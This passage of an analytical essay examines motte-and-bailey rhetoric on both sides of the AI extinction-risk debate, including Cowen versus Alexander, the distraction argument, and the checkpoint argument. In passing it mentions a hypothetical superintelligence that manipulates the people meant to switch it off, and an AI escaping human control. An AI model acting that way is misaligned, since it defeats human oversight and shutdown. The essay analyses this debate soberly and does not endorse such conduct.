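This isn't enough to establish the charge against Verdon. Having no allegiance to biology is different from wanting machines to replace people, and another commenter read one of his tweets as "not necessarily extinction". A third reader thought the manifesto had deliberately made explicit the idea that humanity isn't special. If so, Verdon stated his bailey openly. Neither the manifesto nor the introduction to the interview shows him answering an objection about replacing humans by talking only about growth. Nesov's successionist therefore remains hypothetical, with no named accelerationist as an example.

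Attributing Verdon's views to everyone who likes the label would be even less fair. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that some technology figures add "e/acc" to their online names to show solidarity, and suggests that people in the movement are clearer about what they oppose than what they support. An investor who uses the label may simply dislike regulation.

### From "nobody can know" to "it will be fine"

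In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticized the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, for a sceptical argument that Alexander called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Someone commits this fallacy by reasoning that a situation is so uncertain that nobody has any idea how it will go, so it will be fine.

In the essay that Alexander quoted, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen pointed out that nobody foresaw the long-term effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He thought nobody could foresee AI's either: "Not you, not Eliezer, not Sam Altman, and not your next-door neighbor." He was distressed to see people argue themselves into treating existential risk from AI as a major concern. He wrote that people grow more pessimistic the longer they argue, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to see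 how a complicated future would fit together. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", but said the same of every other future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander couldn't tell what the strongest version of this was, so he tried three.

The first is that almost nothing has ever killed humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander replied that the answer depends on what you compare AI with. Perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counted about a dozen occasions on which a species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and said that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. (Palaeontologists would dispute the second count, but he meant it to show how easily people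 can produce such figures.)

The second is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so it must be improbable. Alexander imagined a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and anyone could keep inventing harmless explanations until "they kill us all" was one item in a hundred. That wouldn't make its probability 1 percent, because the items need not be equally likely.

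The third is that if nobody can prove a danger, we should treat its probability as zero. He compared this to people saying early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, before anyone had studied the question.

Alexander put the risk from AI at 33 percent and asked what Cowen's number was. He suspected that the phrase "distant possibility" let Cowen admit that the risk wasn't zero while telling readers not to worry, without checking whether any particular number justified both. That would make the phrase one of Shackel's "Troll's Truisms", which can be read either as something almost everyone accepts or as something that needs an argument.

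Alexander's own reasoning has a similar weakness. He said that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. But a person who knows nothing about AI can't give 50 percent each to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little", because at most one of them can be true and the total would be 150 percent. As with the starship, the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. His post also calls the 33 percent a chance of "existential risk" in one place and of "human extinction" in another, the same confusion that affects the survey figures.

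### What Cowen was arguing

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander's post was "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that "this is all happening anyway", along with his argument about China and the possibility that nobody can make AI safer until they have seen more of it. He also complained that Alexander hadn't considered Knightian uncertainty, which people can't express as a probability.

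He had a point. In a part of the essay that Alexander didn't quote, Cowen imagines someone asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option. Most of his readers grew up in a period of American dominance and slow technological change, and he argues that this period will end anyway, so they may as well get the benefits of AI. If the United States waits, he says, it may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He also supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

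In the formula for judging a policy, *r* is the share of the risk that a pause would remove, and Cowen was mostly arguing that it is close to zero. If he was right, a pause would be a bad idea even if the risk was high. This is a real argument, and very different from "therefore, it'll be fine", the phrase Alexander used, so Alexander was attacking a bailey that Cowen had not quite asserted.

But Cowen also told readers that the risk "should not impress you very much", and the criticism does apply to that claim, because it is about *p*, the probability of catastrophe. Cowen thought "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", but many different scenarios could end in extinction. If there are a hundred equally likely scenarios and everyone dies in fifteen of them, each scenario has a probability of 1 percent, but the chance of extinction is 15 percent.

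Cowen wasn't consistently agnostic either. He said that nobody can foresee AI's effects, but in the same essay he predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. If the uncertainty is Knightian, he has no more basis for calling extinction unlikely than Alexander has for calling it 33 percent likely.

A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* said real agnosticism would make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Agnosticism can be a good reason to reject near certainty, but not to stop worrying.

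When Alexander challenged Cowen's view of the risk, Cowen spent much of his reply on whether anyone could stop AI. He had argued from the start that nobody could, and he didn't claim to have meant only that the future is uncertain, so the reply looks only a little like a retreat. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* that he had answered again, and that part of the dispute was over whether he had misunderstood the original essay. Cowen made a weak inference and Alexander inflated the bailey, which is close to what Chappell calls a schmotte-and-bailey.

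### Were the doomsayers always wrong?

Another sceptical argument is that fear of AI is the latest in a long line of failed prophecies. This argument led to an accusation on LessWrong after someone posted an essay there, "The Doomers Were Right". The essay argued that people who warned about earlier inventions and social changes were often right by their own standards, because things they valued did disappear.

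A sceptic who had earlier published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, about a widely read AI forecast, objected in the comments. The sceptic listed failed predictions, including a recent date for the Rapture and mass death from the Y2K computer bug, and said that picking examples on either side was a poor way to judge a new prediction. According to this commenter, sceptics claim that people are biased towards apocalyptic thinking, not that technology never does harm.

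Somebody defending the essay replied that the sceptic's argument seemed like a motte-and-bailey. The motte was the claim about bias, and the bailey was a general "vibe" that doomsayers have always been wrong. But the accuser quoted nobody asserting the bailey, and the sceptic had just said that a list of failures settles nothing. If the charge fails against an advocate for lack of a quotation, it has to fail against a sceptic for the same reason.

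The vibe also exists outside that discussion. In *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), McKenzie asked whether Yudkowsky was a false prophet like Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which is also about why so many people expect technology to destroy civilization, openly makes the modest claim that each prediction has "its own internal reasoning which should be evaluated apart from the broader trend". The two pieces are by different writers making different arguments, so neither writer is responsible for defending the other's claims.

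We can learn something about people who predict disaster from their past failures. If the famines Ehrlich predicted had happened on schedule, people would have survived to record that he was right. Predictions of human extinction are different, because anyone alive to count them will find that every one has failed so far, even if some of the dangers were serious.

Commenters also disagreed about Y2K. Some thought it did little damage because the warnings had led people to fix their software, while others had heard that countries that did much less work also came through unharmed. The better warnings were easy to test, because an engineer could set a computer's clock to one second before midnight on 31 December 1999 and wait. Nobody can run a test like that on superintelligence, so it is harder to confirm the warnings or trust the reassurances.

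### From "not the most urgent" to "safe to ignore"

Many critics of AI risk messaging say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is causing now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this "distraction argument" as premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. It also lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
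2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives have long been prominent in policy debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

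The second premise is doubtful because attention isn't always fixed. A public that worries about extinction may also want stricter rules for today's AI. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some distraction was possible. For instance, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about current harms but useless against a takeover.

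They were probably a little too confident. A governor's signature shows that lawmakers haven't forgotten current harms, but it can't show what else they would have done with the time they spent on extinction risk. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call for a prohibition.

Even if the distraction argument is sound, it is about how people spend their attention, not how likely extinction is. A hospital may spend so much time planning for a pandemic that it neglects its patients, and there may still be a pandemic. To get from "extinction isn't the most urgent concern" to "we can ignore it", a sceptic has to argue either that the probability is tiny or that nothing we do now would help.

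Some sceptics do argue for the stronger claim. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told El País in 2024 that the focus on existential threats takes attention away from more important things. She also called the danger "very unlikely and speculative", and said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. Her reason may be wrong, but it is a reason for the stronger claim. Swoboda and colleagues also report that Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said current problems deserve our full attention, which taken literally leaves none for extinction. But this is a paraphrase, and they don't report him retreating to a weaker claim. The Montreal researchers, who insist that they don't deny AI's other harms, wanted some research on extinction to continue.

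Vague terms can hide the missing step. Swoboda and colleagues found that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. If "existential" means "long-term", then by definition extinction can't be urgent, and a sceptic never has to dispute an estimate like Christiano's for the next three years. Swoboda and colleagues found that people worried about AI, including Yoshua Bengio, also used terms loosely.

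### Two more arguments that prove less than they seem to

Swoboda and colleagues also examined what they call the argument from human frailty, which is that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, ignorance and malice. On this view, we already have good reasons to work on those failings, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

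They offered the counterexample of several groups of researchers who each act sensibly without knowing about the others, but whose results might be dangerous in combination. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but always answering this way stretches "frailty" to cover the cause of any technological disaster, which makes the premise true but uninformative. The premise also doesn't show that takeover research is unnecessary, since such research might be how people discover which failings matter.

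This is the clearest motte-and-bailey on the sceptical side, but its defender is hypothetical. Swoboda and colleagues say they are reconstructing lines of thought, not attributing whole arguments to particular people. Their paper can show only that a sceptic could retreat this way, not that any has.

The third argument, which the Montreal researchers also made, is that people could intervene at several checkpoints along the way. Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "straightforward: don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse, which is a change of mind and not a retreat.)

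Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could manipulate the people meant to switch it off. Even if they are wrong, the argument shows only that humans could prevent a disaster. Concluding that they will leaves the same gap as concluding that AI will kill us because it could. Pinker's advice not to build such a system is also hard to use against the people who signed the 2025 statement, since they asked for the same thing.

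### A sceptical position that says what it accepts

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, show how sceptics can make such accusations harder to sustain. They began the announcement of their new research organization, STABL, by stating what they believe. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, though they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced.

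Kapoor and colleagues reject two conclusions. The first is that superintelligence will transform society on its own, whatever the obstacles. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. The second is that existing professions and institutions should stay as they are and technology should fit around them. They think the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. They want many defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them and society's resilience at the center.

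Their example is medicine. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a doubter answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the doubter about the trials, but then ask whether people could run them faster.

An opponent might still make the charge against the phrase "normal technology", which Narayanan and Kapoor made popular, because it sounds as though AI is nothing special. But their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains in its opening lines that electricity and the internet are "normal" in this sense. Like Berger and Luckmann, they chose a title that sounds bolder than their definition. When they call AI transformative in 2026, they are repeating what they wrote in 2025, not retreating to a weaker claim.

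They don't state how likely a catastrophe is in any of the four theses that introduce STABL, so a reader can't tell whether they would accept the serious-risk claim. They are also a little unfair to the critics they group with the company heads. Someone can think that hospitals and governments will adopt AI slowly and still want to slow its development, because an AI that escaped human control might act before those institutions adopt it.

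### If both sides do it

None of this helps an advocate who has retreated from "will" to "could". If the campaigner in the invented exchange replied that Cowen reasons badly too, the engineer's question about certainty would still be unanswered. Similarly, a sceptic who complains about the title of a book has not defended the claim that "we can ignore extinction".

People on both sides of this debate slide between bold and safe claims, and they do so when they are right as well as when they are wrong. This weakens the charge as evidence about AI, which is how some critics use it when they suggest that people warning of the danger wouldn't need to argue this way if it were real. If such slides are about equally common whether or not AI is dangerous, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and catching someone in one should barely change estimates of the risk.
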